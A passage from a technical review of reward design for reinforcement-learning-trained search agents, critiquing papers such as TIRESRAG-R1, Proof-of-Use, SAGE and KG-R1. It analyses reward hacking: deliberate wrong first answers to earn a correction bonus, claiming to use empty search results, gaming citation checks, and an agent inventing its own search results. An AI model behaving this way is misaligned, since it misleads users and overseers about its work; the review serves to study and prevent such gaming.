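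Choosing which facts to look up can save far more searches than mixing policies at random. Suppose the model's 0.6 reflects knowledge instead of luck, so it is sure and correct about 60 per cent of the facts and knows nothing about the rest. If it searches only for the facts it lacks, and the retriever finds the right passage 75 per cent of the time, each fact is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. The agent reaches the full accuracy of 0.81 with an average of 0.8 searches per question, within the budget of one.

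## Reasoning-quality terms: paying for sufficient evidence, sound reasoning and self-correction

A search agent can find the right passage and still answer wrongly. A reward based only on the answer then gives the whole run zero, including the good search, and a penalty for resource use lowers the score further. Some designers therefore score the evidence and the reasoning as well as the answer.

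He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, measured how often agents fail this way. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on 500 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. GPT-4o then judged whether the documents and reasoning in each run were enough to derive the reference answer.

| Outcome | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
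| Right, sufficient evidence | 245 | 93 |
| Right, insufficient evidence | 16 | 0 |
| Wrong, sufficient evidence | 114 | 127 |
| Wrong, insufficient evidence | 125 | 280 |

By these counts, the evidence was sufficient for 48 per cent of the wrong answers on 2WikiMultihopQA (114 of 239) and 31 per cent on MuSiQue (127 of 407). The paper's text swaps the two percentages. The counts are probably right, because its separate breakdown of errors gives the share with sufficient evidence as 47.7 per cent, which is 114 out of 239.

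For that breakdown, He and colleagues read the failed runs and sorted them by hand. In 30.2 per cent, the model mistook an irrelevant passage for the one it needed, and in 22.1 per cent it stopped with only part of the evidence. Among the runs with sufficient evidence, the most common error (25.6 per cent of all failures) was a false conclusion from correct facts. One model found that two directors were born in 1936 and 1923 and concluded that the one born in 1936 was older. In another 16.4 per cent of failures, the reasoning did not match the evidence.

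In the last 5.7 per cent, the reasoning was right but the answer did not follow from it. The example given for this group is doubtful. The model finds that one director died in 2007 and the other in 2012, concludes that the second died earlier, and then names the first director's film. The conclusion about who died earlier agrees with the reference answer but contradicts the dates. Reasoning is hard to grade even for people who read it closely, and the reward that He and colleagues built on this analysis uses a small language model to grade it.

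### The terms of TIRESRAG-R1

Their agent, TIRESRAG-R1, searches and reasons in a loop like Search-R1's. After it answers, it may reflect once, which can include more searching, and submit a second answer. The last answer counts. The reward is

$$R = F_1 + a_t\,(0.6\,T + 0.3\,S + 0.3\,C),$$

where $a_t$ is a weight that starts near 1 and falls late in training. The other terms are:

- $S$, for sufficiency, is 1 if a language model with 8 billion parameters judges that the documents and reasoning are enough to derive the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
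- $T$, for thinking, is a score from 0 to 1 that the same model gives for logic, use of the evidence, avoidance of unsupported assumptions, and brevity.
- $C$, for correction, is +1 if the second answer is right and the first was wrong, −1 if the second is wrong and the first was right, and 0 otherwise. An answer counts as right here if it contains the reference.

The sufficiency judge sees the reference answer because the judge accepted insufficient evidence more often without it. The agent never sees the reference answer, so it cannot copy it into its reasoning. But the judge reads the agent's reasoning along with the documents. If the agent states a birthplace from memory as though it had read it somewhere, the judge may count the statement as evidence. He and colleagues do not report testing this.

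The sufficiency term also changes which policy is best. When an agent is certain of a fact, it earns 1 by answering from memory and 1.3 by first retrieving the passage that confirms it (leaving the thinking score aside). If the designer cares only about accuracy, this rewards unnecessary searching. The experiments, however, show no sign of extra searching. TIRESRAG-R1 averaged 2.35 searches per question, compared with 2.40 for a version of Search-R1 that He and colleagues retrained on the same data.

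The thinking score has the largest weight. A wrong answer with perfect reasoning and sufficient evidence earns 0.9, just below the 1 that a right answer earns with neither. Every fully right answer therefore outranks every fully wrong one, at least if the agent doesn't revise its answer. As with DeepRAG's reward, ranking single runs correctly doesn't guarantee that the policy with the highest average reward is the one the designer wants. Raising the thinking score by 0.4 adds as much reward as raising accuracy by 24 percentage points. Ignoring the other terms, a policy that is right 81 per cent of the time with an average thinking score of 0.5 earns 0.81 + 0.30 = 1.11, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.9 earns 0.60 + 0.54 = 1.14.

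*A-RSI* (2026), a paper on models that train on self-generated tasks, tested how a reward with several terms scored answers to 1,000 training tasks. The right answer always outranked the wrong one, but among wrong answers, better formatting or a firm commitment to an answer could still raise the reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a gate against such gains, which multiplies the extra terms by correctness instead of adding them, so that a wrong answer earns no reward for its form. In the example above, the accurate policy would then earn 0.81 × 1.3 ≈ 1.05 and the other 0.60 × 1.54 ≈ 0.92. But a group with only wrong answers would give no training signal, even though judging the evidence might be most useful on those questions.

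He and colleagues instead penalise disagreement between the scores by subtracting a small amount from the advantage when the product of the group-normalised scores for sufficiency, thinking and answer is negative. As intended, this penalises a bad answer that follows good evidence and good reasoning. However, it doesn't penalise a lucky guess, because poor evidence and poor reasoning with a right answer give a positive product.

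### A reward for deliberate errors

The correction term was meant to teach the agent to repair its mistakes. It gives nothing to an agent that is right the first time, which creates an incentive to make a mistake on purpose. With $a_t$ near 1 and the evidence and thinking scores left aside, the possible outcomes are:

| First answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No revision | 1 |
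| Wrong | Right | 1.3 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

In the running example, an agent that searches for both facts and gives its best answer gets an average reward of 0.81. If it first writes an answer it knows to be wrong, its average reward rises to 0.81 × 1.3 ≈ 1.05. This adds no risk, because only the last answer counts. A lower thinking score could cancel the gain, but it would have to fall by about 0.4, and the judge is prompted to assess only the reasoning, not the answer. Gating the extra terms by correctness does not help either, since the final answer is right.

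GRPO would reinforce the trick of making a deliberate error and then correcting it, once it occurred. Suppose that in a group of five trajectories, the number used in the paper, one uses this trick, two are right at once and two are wrong. The advantages are about +1.16 for the trajectory with the deliberate error, +0.62 for each one that was right at once and −1.20 for each wrong one.

He and colleagues do not report that their agent did this. They mention that few training examples needed reflection. The agent may therefore seldom have received the bonus, and GRPO cannot reinforce behaviour that never appears in a group. In that case, training did not find the flawed optimum. First-answer accuracy would fall if the agent had learned the trick, so it would settle the question, but the paper reports only final-answer accuracy.

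The same exploit has occurred elsewhere. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) trains a model to answer, face a challenge and then give a final answer, with a reward for correcting a flawed first answer. The paper reports that, during runs in its own codebase, the model learned to give worse first answers. It therefore tracks first-answer accuracy as a control, and that accuracy does not fall in its published comparison.

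Penalizing reflection that doesn't help still leaves an incentive to make a deliberate error and then correct it. *M3-AD* (2026), which detects industrial faults in images, gives a reward for correcting a wrong verdict, a larger penalty for changing a right verdict to a wrong one, and a small penalty for any reflection that brings no improvement. A right verdict without reflection earns 0 from this term, so a deliberate error followed by a correction earns more.

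### Potential-based shaping

This kind of problem appeared in reinforcement learning long before language models. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back therefore gives a total of +1, and the agent can repeat the two steps forever.

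Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general remedy. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each step the reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

An agent that moves to a state of higher potential gains, and it loses the same amount if it moves back (apart from discounting). Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal. Without discounting, the reason is easy to see, since the additions over a whole run cancel in pairs:

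$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The undiscounted case also requires the potential to be 0 once the episode ends. Every run from the same starting state then receives the same total shaping reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Klassen notes that the result also covers near-optimal policies, because every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

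The correction term can be based on a potential that equals 0.3 while the agent's latest answer is right and 0 otherwise, including before the first answer and after the episode ends.

| First answer | Final answer | At first answer | At revision | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No revision | +0.3 | – | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
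| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The path with a deliberate error and the path that is correct from the start now get the same total. If the designer forgot to return the potential to 0 at the end, both would get +0.3, and the term would amount to a larger reward for correct answers.

A shaping term that totals zero has no effect on GRPO with one advantage per trajectory, because every run on a question receives the same addition, which disappears when the trainer subtracts the group's mean. Shaping helps methods that credit steps separately. In the running example, let the potential be the chance of a right answer if the agent answered at once, which is 0.36 before any search, 0.54 after one and 0.81 after two. The first search then immediately earns +0.18, the second earns +0.27, and a repeated query earns nothing. The two-search policy still beats answering from memory by 0.45. A poor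 choice of potential may slow learning, but it cannot make a worse policy optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The sufficiency and thinking terms are therefore not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A designer who values documentary support for its own sake does not need this guarantee, because the terms are meant to change which policy is optimal.

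Other methods reward correction without reinforcing the original error. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards only the reflection tokens. *ScRPO* (2025) collects the model's wrong solutions in a pool, later includes them in the prompt, and again trains only on the reflection. In MDP terms, the error becomes part of the agent's starting state instead of one of its actions, so the agent gets no credit for making it.

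Scoring steps by rollouts has a related weakness, because a wrong step gets a high value if the model usually corrects it later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find such corrections in successful rollouts, and counts those rollouts as failures for the corrected step. This is right if the label is meant to show whether the step was sound, but the original estimate was right as a measure of expected return.

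### When the extra terms apply

He and colleagues feared that the agent would learn to satisfy the extra terms and neglect the answer, so they reduce the weight of those terms during training:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\frac{t - 0.9\,T}{10}\right)},$$

where $T$ is here the total number of training steps. In a run of 200 steps, the weight is 0.95 at step 150, 0.5 at step 180 and 0.12 at the end. Its average over the run is 0.89, so the extra terms, including the bonus for a corrected error, count almost fully for most of training. The width of the drop is a fixed number of steps, which makes the final weight depend on the length of the run. In a run of 75 steps it would end at 0.32.

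The paper's pseudocode swaps $t$ and $T$ in the formula. In a run of 200 steps, the weight would then start near zero and never exceed 0.12, so the extra terms would have little effect. In the paper's written description, the weight stays high and drops late, which matches the first version.

The comparison of schedules supports keeping the terms in place for a long time. Steadily reducing their weight from the start lowered exact match by an average of 2.35 points, and keeping the weight constant did somewhat worse than dropping it late.

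### Results with a 3-billion-parameter model

The table gives exact-match percentages for models that started from the same instruct model. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores. "Filtering" removes questions on which the trajectories are all right or all wrong, and "difficulty weighting" gives more weight to questions for which the trajectories rarely found sufficient evidence.

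| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 36.4 | 46.4 | 16.2 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| Search-R1, retrained | 37.4 | 47.6 | 16.2 | 40.2 | 35.4 |
| TIRESRAG-R1 | 41.0 | 52.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 | 39.3 |
| Without thinking score | 39.8 | 44.8 | 14.8 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| Without sufficiency | 37.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| Without correction term | 37.8 | 44.6 | 10.8 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
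| Without disagreement penalty | 38.0 | 44.2 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 34.3 |
| Without difficulty weighting | 38.2 | 49.2 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 34.9 |
| Without filtering | 18.8 | 21.4 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 16.4 |

The headline gain of 5.8 points is over LeTS, another method with process rewards. Because LeTS's code was not public, He and colleagues copied its scores from the LeTS paper. The gain over Search-R1, which they trained themselves, is about 4 points. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the 3.8-point difference there amounts to about five answers.

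Filtering had by far the largest effect. Without it, training collapsed and the agent did much worse than one trained with plain GRPO, which also lacks the filter. The table has no row for plain GRPO with filtering, so it doesn't show how much the filter would help on its own.

The effects of the three reward terms are suspiciously large. Removing the thinking score lowers performance by 5 points, and removing either of the others lowers it by about 8, yet all three together, with the filter and the other adjustments, add less than 6 points to plain GRPO. The terms may work only in combination. Results may also vary a good deal from run to run, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show this.

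The drop after removing the correction term is the strangest result, because the term should have made little difference if few examples needed reflection. Variation between runs may have caused the drop, or the agent may have corrected itself more often than the paper's remark suggests. An agent that had learned to make deliberate errors would also correct itself often, which is another reason to want the first-answer figures.

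All these results come from models with 3 billion parameters. He and colleagues did not test larger models, citing limited computing resources. A stronger model makes fewer errors in reading dates, so it might gain less from a thinking score. It might also learn sooner to make deliberate errors for the reward.

### Language models as judges

A judge's score is a prediction of quality, and training moves the agent towards whatever the judge scores highly. The score may match actual quality well at first. But as the agent changes, it produces text unlike any the designer used to check the judge, and a judging error that hardly mattered before can become the easiest source of reward.

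*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence, mostly from mathematics and programming. Judges that score individual steps are often better than those that score whole answers at choosing among finished candidates. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can do better. Step-level judges may also lead to severe reward hacking there, which the survey links to their noisier scores. This fits the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose scoring model helped when it chose among an agent's proposed actions without changing the agent's weights. A faulty judge has far fewer chances to do harm when it chooses among a few candidates than when it guides thousands of training updates.

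The survey also finds that many judges become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes; all three can change while an agent trains. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is also not a dependable guide to its usefulness in training. A judge that labels 90 per cent of ordinary solutions correctly may still give the highest scores to one unusual style of bad reasoning, and a test set of ordinary solutions would not reveal this.

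Judges that write a critique before scoring typically do better than judges of the same size that return only a number. TIRESRAG-R1 uses both kinds of judging. To score sufficiency, the judge lists the sub-questions that lead to the answer and checks each against the text. To score thinking, which has twice the weight, the judge must return only a number.

He and colleagues tried judges of different sizes. Exact match on HotpotQA rose slightly, from 39.4 to 40.4 per cent (five more questions in 500), when the judge grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters. They did not have people check the judge's scores at the end of training, so it is unclear whether high scores still meant good reasoning by then. In one of their training curves, the answer reward stayed about as high without the thinking term as with it, while the thinking score fluctuated and declined. The agent could evidently answer the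 training questions equally well with reasoning that the judge scored lower.

### An agent that scores its own searches

*Evaluate-as-Action* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate judge. After every search, the agent must write an assessment of the results and a score from 0 to 10. The program then replies with one of three fixed messages, chosen by the score alone, without reading the assessment or the documents. If the score is 3 or lower, the message tells the agent to disregard the results and rephrase the query. If the score is middling, it suggests searching further. If the score is above 7, it tells the agent to use the results as primary evidence.

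An agent that grades itself might be expected to give itself tens. The design removes the most obvious reason for doing so, because the score is not part of the reward. The agent earns the F1 of its final answer if it follows the required format, and 0 if it does not. The scores only determine how GRPO divides the advantage among the searches of a run. If search $k$ received the score $z_k$, and $\tilde z_k$ is that score after subtracting the run's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the trainer multiplies the advantage for that part of the run by

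$$1 + \lambda_k \tilde z_k, \qquad \lambda_k = 0.1 + 0.4\,\frac{z_k}{10},$$

with a tiny positive minimum so that the sign never changes. For a run with two searches, this gives:

| Scores | Multipliers |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| 8 and 7 | 1.42 and 0.62 |
| 10 and 1 | 1.50 and 0.86 |

Identical scores cancel, so an agent gains nothing by giving itself a 10 every time. The scores also affect the run itself. If the agent gives a useless result a 9, the program prompts it to rely on that result, which makes a wrong answer more likely.

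Oddly, though, the formula discounts a search least when the agent considers it worthless. A search that scores 1 next to a 10 keeps 86 per cent of its advantage, while one that scores 7 next to an 8 keeps only 62 per cent. With two searches, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the size of the gap between the scores, and $\lambda_k$ then shrinks the adjustment for low scores. In a run with a single search, the multiplier is always 1.

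The update never compares a score with the quality of the documents, although Shu and colleagues claim that it penalises badly calibrated scores. Suppose that, for the film question, the first search fails, but the agent gives it a 9 and recalls the director correctly anyway. The second search finds the biography and gets a 5, and the answer is right. The multipliers are 1.46 and 0.70, so the failed search receives about twice as much credit as the successful one. The update reinforces a misplaced high score when the answer is right and discourages it when the answer is wrong. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, these effects should roughly balance if the scores are unrelated to success. The agent therefore has little reason to inflate its scores, but also little direct pressure to make them accurate. The paper includes one worked example with sensible scores but does not measure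 calibration.

The ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model suggests that the evaluation step helps more than using its scores to rescale the advantages. Average exact match on four multi-hop sets was 41.0 per cent for the full method, 39.8 without the rescaling and 33.5 without the evaluation step. So 6.3 points of the 7.5-point gain remained when the scores did not affect the update. The other 1.2 points are uncertain, because a second table gives 40.1 per cent for the full method at what appear to be the same settings.

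The larger gain may come from the written assessment, which makes the agent reread the documents, or from the program's messages, which encourage it to search again. Shu and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately. The format was also hard to learn. Without first imitating 2,000 runs from a larger model, the agent reached only 17.1 per cent, because malformed runs received no reward however good their answers were.

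### Reasoning that earns no reward

Reasoning can go wrong in training even when the reward has no term for it. Xu and colleagues, who compared exact match with F1 as training rewards, also compared two prompts. The first, from Search-R1, requires the agent to reason in a marked block whenever it receives new information, while the second instructs it to use the search results directly. They trained the agent with PPO and an exact-match reward under both prompts.

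Training with Search-R1's prompt ended in the collapse mentioned earlier, as the agent wrote more and more reasoning blocks. A run from shortly before the collapse shows how this began. Asked when the Jaguars, an American football team, last reached the playoffs, the agent wrote several blocks that contained only fragments, including the wrong year, 2007. It then searched, wrote one block containing only "2017" and one empty block, and answered correctly. Because an outcome reward strengthens everything in a successful run, the full reward for this run also strengthened the empty block.

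Before the collapse, the number of blocks in a run correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. This was measured over ten training steps according to the main text and 100 according to the appendix. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent had found a shortcut in which more blocks went with more reward. But exact match gives no reward for blocks, so the shortcut is not an optimum of the reward. The association may have begun by chance, and the updates may then have amplified it until the agent no longer reached an answer.

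The correlation could also arise because the calculation pools different questions. If the agent wrote more blocks on easy questions, the correlation would be positive even if the blocks had no effect. Comparing several runs on the same question would separate the two explanations.

Training was stable with the prompt that does not require reasoning, and results were slightly better. Average exact match was 0.422 against 0.403 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.297 against 0.289 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 0.066 higher on HotpotQA and 0.047 higher on Bamboogle, but 0.026 lower on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.007 lower on MuSiQue. All four datasets need several searches.

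Xu and colleagues also found that Search-R1 runs with longer reasoning were less accurate, but harder questions probably require more reasoning and more often end in a wrong answer. The comparison of prompts is better evidence because it uses the same questions. It shows that these models can do without written reasoning on fairly short tasks, where the larger model searches about twice and the smaller one only once. This does not contradict the gains He and colleagues report from scoring the reasoning, because their agents always had to reason in writing. Neither study compared an agent trained without written reasoning to one trained with scored reasoning, so it is unknown whether scoring the reasoning works better than leaving it out.

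## Rewards for searching and citing: retrieval that plays no part in the answer

A simple program can count an agent's searches and check that a cited document exists, while scoring the agent's reasoning requires a judge. Designers who want answers based on documents can therefore reward searching and citing directly, but an agent can do both without basing its answer on anything it found.

Take the director's birthplace in the running example. The retriever finds the biography with probability 0.75, and the model remembers the town with probability 0.6. If the two are independent, the 90 per cent of answers that are right after a search divide as follows:

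| Biography | Memory | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Wrong | 0.30 |
| Found | Right | 0.45 |
| Not found | Right | 0.15 |

The search changes the outcome only in the first row, which accounts for a third of the right answers. In the second row, an agent that reads the town in the biography can produce the same query, citation and answer as one that ignores the biography.

A reward computed from that one trajectory cannot distinguish these two agents. The answer's dependence on the documents is a property of the policy, given by how much $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, D)$ differs from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, D')$, where $y$ is the answer, $x$ the question, $D$ the retrieved documents and $D'$ an altered version of them. A trajectory contains only $D$, so to measure dependence, the trainer has to show the model documents that the search engine did not return.

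### Tool-call hacking

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PoU*, use the term "tool-call hacking" for tool calls that raise an agent's reward even though the agent makes no real use of the evidence they return. The signs they describe are that the agent comes to rely on a small part of its toolset and that its reasoning mentions search results without depending on them.

Ma and colleagues' evidence for the narrowing comes from DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the live web with rewards for format and for the final answer. It has a web search tool and a browser that opens the search results. They trained a second version, DeepResearcher+, with the same data and settings but added a tool that searches a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities. They then counted tool calls on 1,000 test questions. PoU (Proof-of-Use) is their own agent.

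| Share of tool calls (%) | PoU | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 20.7 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| Web search | 51.8 | 88.4 | 94.6 |
| Knowledge graph | 27.5 | no such tool | 2.2 |

With a third tool available, the agent used web search even more and almost stopped opening pages. This is a weakness, but it's doubtful that it is reward hacking. Tool calls earn no reward in themselves, so the agent gains from preferring web search only if that leads to more right answers. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a tool that happens to succeed early in training gets reinforced, and the agent stops using the others before it has learned what they are good for. If so, the reward is sound and the problem is that the agent explores too little during training.

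For the second sign, they replaced the text of tool responses with the single word "content". In its next reasoning step, DeepResearcher claimed to have found the information and moved on to the next check. PoU marked the result as unhelpful and turned to another tool. This is much closer to the definition, because nothing in the response could have supported DeepResearcher's claim. Ma and colleagues say that the pattern is consistent across questions, but they illustrate it with one step and give no rates.

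### The three parts of the Proof-of-Use reward

After its first search, PoU must begin each piece of reasoning by stating whether the latest results were helpful ("yes" or "no") and then listing the identifiers of the documents it relies on, or "null" if it relies on none. The reward has three parts.

The citation reward is +1 for a step that meets three conditions and −1 otherwise. The program must be able to read the verdict, a "yes" must come with at least one citation and a "no" with none, and every cited identifier must appear in the results. The run's score $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the average over its steps, or 0 if the agent never used a tool.

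The perturbation reward tests whether the verdict depends on the documents. Let $q$ be the model's probability of "yes" with the real results and $q'$ its probability of "yes" after the program has altered them. If the verdict was "yes", the program replaces the cited text with unrelated snippets, and the reward is $q - q'$. If the verdict was "no", it replaces one document with a passage that a language model has written to look relevant, and the reward is $q' - q$. For example, a model that answered "yes" and gave it a probability of 0.9 with the real biography and 0.2 with an unrelated text would earn 0.7. In the main experiments, the program tests only one randomly chosen step per run, because each further test adds considerable computation to training.

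The answer reward averages the F1 score with an alignment score of 0, 0.5 or 1, for which GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer follows from the cited evidence. The whole reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pert}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(R_{\text{align}} + F_1)\right),$$

and a run with the wrong overall format earns −1.

In the perturbation test, the program alters the documents and records the model's new probability for the verdict. The model never writes a new answer, so the test does not check whether the answer changes, although the name Proof-of-Use suggests that it does. The reward also depends on the model's own probabilities, which makes it a function of the policy as well as of the state and action, so it is not an MDP reward by definition. GRPO still treats it as a fixed number. The eight runs in a group come from the same weights, so some of the difference in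 their perturbation rewards will reflect which step the program happened to test.

### Declaring every result unhelpful

By the printed formula, an agent earns the full citation reward of +1 if it searches once, declares the results unhelpful, cites nothing and answers from memory. The program can parse its verdict, the verdict "no" is consistent with the citation "null", and the agent gives no identifiers that could be false.

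The next table compares this agent with three others to show whether the other terms close this gap. It assumes that the cited documents support a right answer but not a wrong one, and that the judge gives 0 when there is no evidence. It also counts the perturbation reward as 0 for a run without a search, because the formula would have nothing to average.

| Behaviour | Citation | Perturbation | Total, right answer | Total, wrong answer |
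|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Searches, always "no", cites nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Searches, always "yes", cites everything | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Verdict follows the documents | 1 | up to 1 | up to 1.00 | up to 0.67 |

Always answering "no" is not the best policy when the search engine returns useful documents. An agent that never changes its verdict gets nothing from the perturbation test, and one that cites nothing should get nothing for alignment, which together lower its reward for a right answer by up to 0.5. But the formula sets the alignment score to 0 only if the agent never searched or if no step passed the citation check, and steps that cite nothing do pass. If the judge, GPT-4o-mini, recognised the answer as true and accepted it without evidence, the agent's total reward would rise to 0.67.

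The other terms therefore make the empty citation a poor choice, but the agent still earns a reward for it. One pointless search adds 0.33 to the reward of an agent that would otherwise answer from memory, twice what F1 contributes for a completely right answer. A wrong answer with well-chosen citations can earn 0.67, more than a right answer from memory with or without the pointless search. A designer could give 0 instead of +1 for "no" with "null", so that a pointless search would earn the same as no search. But an honest "no" after a failed search would then earn less on the citation term than a careless "yes".

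In practice the agent was unlikely to stop citing altogether. It was first trained to imitate GPT-5 runs that followed the required format, so it could already cite when reinforcement learning started.

The table's last row shows a more serious gap. An agent can judge correctly which passages are relevant, cite them, and still take its answer from memory. Its verdict changes when the text is altered and its answer agrees with the evidence, so it receives the full reward. The reward usefully encourages accurate labelling of sources and answers consistent with them, but it doesn't establish the causal link between evidence and answer that Ma and colleagues claim it does. To establish that link, the program would have to change the town in the biography and let the model answer again.

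Proof-of-Use also leaves the cited snippets unmasked in the loss, whereas retrieved text is usually masked. Ma and colleagues hope this ties the reasoning more closely to the evidence, but it directly affects only how likely the model is to write those snippets itself.

### Results of Proof-of-Use

The agent has 7 billion parameters and was trained on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Ma and colleagues tested it on 512 questions from each of six datasets and on all 125 from Bamboogle. The table compares it with DeepResearcher, the strongest of the earlier agents overall. "Judge" is the percentage of answers that a language model accepted.

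| Question set | DeepResearcher, F1 | PoU, F1 | DeepResearcher, judge | PoU, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52.8 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 59.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| Natural Questions | 39.6 | 45.5 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 78.4 | 77.6 | 85.0 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 71.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 48.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 61.2 |
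| Average | 53.9 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 67.0 |

PoU has the higher judge score on every dataset, but its F1 is lower on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. On HotpotQA, the version of Search-R1 trained from a base model has an F1 of 55.9, which is higher than both agents' scores. The claim that PoU consistently outperforms earlier agents therefore holds only for judge scores.

The reward may not account for all of the gain. PoU also had a knowledge graph that DeepResearcher lacked, and its two largest gains in F1 are on 2WikiMultihopQA and PopQA, which both draw on Wikidata, as the knowledge graph does. A fairer comparison uses two sets of biomedical questions, for which Ma and colleagues added a search tool that none of the agents had seen in training. PoU scored 45.6 and 48.7, against 37.1 and 42.4 for DeepResearcher+, which did have the knowledge graph in training. The knowledge graph therefore can't explain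 this difference, but PoU's imitation of GPT-5 could. That imitation could also explain PoU's balanced use of tools, since PoU had already seen how to use all of them in runs by GPT-5.

The ablations support the reward more directly because they change only the reward. Without the alignment score, training became unstable and collapsed late in the run. Testing two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result.

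### Query rewriters that copy the question

An agent can also write a query that adds nothing to the user's question, one stage earlier in the pipeline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions for a retriever that compares meanings. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents move closer to the top of the first ten results. When they reproduced earlier methods, the model learned to return the user's question unchanged.

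On HotpotQA, the original questions score 0.663 and rewrites by the untrained model score 0.637, so a model that starts rewriting questions lowers its score on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that many retrievers have trained on these same question sets and perform worse even after sensible changes of wording. After training, DeepRetrieval, one of the methods they reproduced, scored barely higher than the original questions on HotpotQA (0.668) and the same as them on the medical set NFCorpus (0.368).

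Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is a failure of training. The reward measures what they want, good retrieval, and it scores a copied question by the results it retrieves. Better rewrites exist, since GPT-4.1 reached 0.712 on HotpotQA without any training, but the model stopped at a policy that was safe and not optimal.

They replaced a prompt that told the model to keep the question if it found nothing better with one that encouraged it to try alternatives. They also subtracted a fixed penalty $p$ when the rewrite was identical to the original.

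| Training on HotpotQA | NDCG@10 | Questions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows keeping the question | 0.671 | 50.9 |
| Prompt that encourages alternatives | 0.694 | 95.1 |
| The same, with the penalty | 0.692 | 99.8 |

The prompt removed nearly all the copies, and the penalty removed the rest. With the penalty, the score fell by 0.002, perhaps because some questions were already as good as they could be, though a difference that small may well be noise. Another variant of SAGE subtracts the median reward of a question's rewrites from each rewrite's reward, which should change nothing under GRPO because the trainer subtracts the group's mean anyway. Yet its scores differ from the plain version's by 0.002 on HotpotQA and 0.026 on NFCorpus.

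The paper gives the penalty for copying, $p$, as 0.05 in the text and 0.02 in the table, and the difference could matter under GRPO. Suppose that 15 of 16 rewrites are copies and the other one lowers the retrieval score by 0.03. That rewrite gets a higher reward than the copies if $p = 0.05$, with an advantage of about +3.87, but a lower reward if $p = 0.02$, with an advantage of about −3.87. The penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by adding a word that doesn't affect the search.

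### Invented search results

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more drastic case. Its agent, KG-R1, has 3 billion parameters and answers questions by querying a knowledge graph up to five times. A query names an entity or a relation, and the server returns whatever is one link away. The agent is rewarded for right answers, but also for correct format, for queries that return something meaningful, and for a right answer appearing anywhere in the retrieved information.

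With a variant of GRPO, the agent correctly answered 82.8 per cent of the fairly simple questions in WebQSP and 65.3 per cent of the harder ones in CWQ. With PPO, these figures fell to 59.6 and 35.7 per cent. The PPO agent had begun to write its own search results in the server's format. When asked who directed *Inception*, it sent a proper query and then wrote a results block that listed Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its answer named Nolan as the director and the other four as co-directors.

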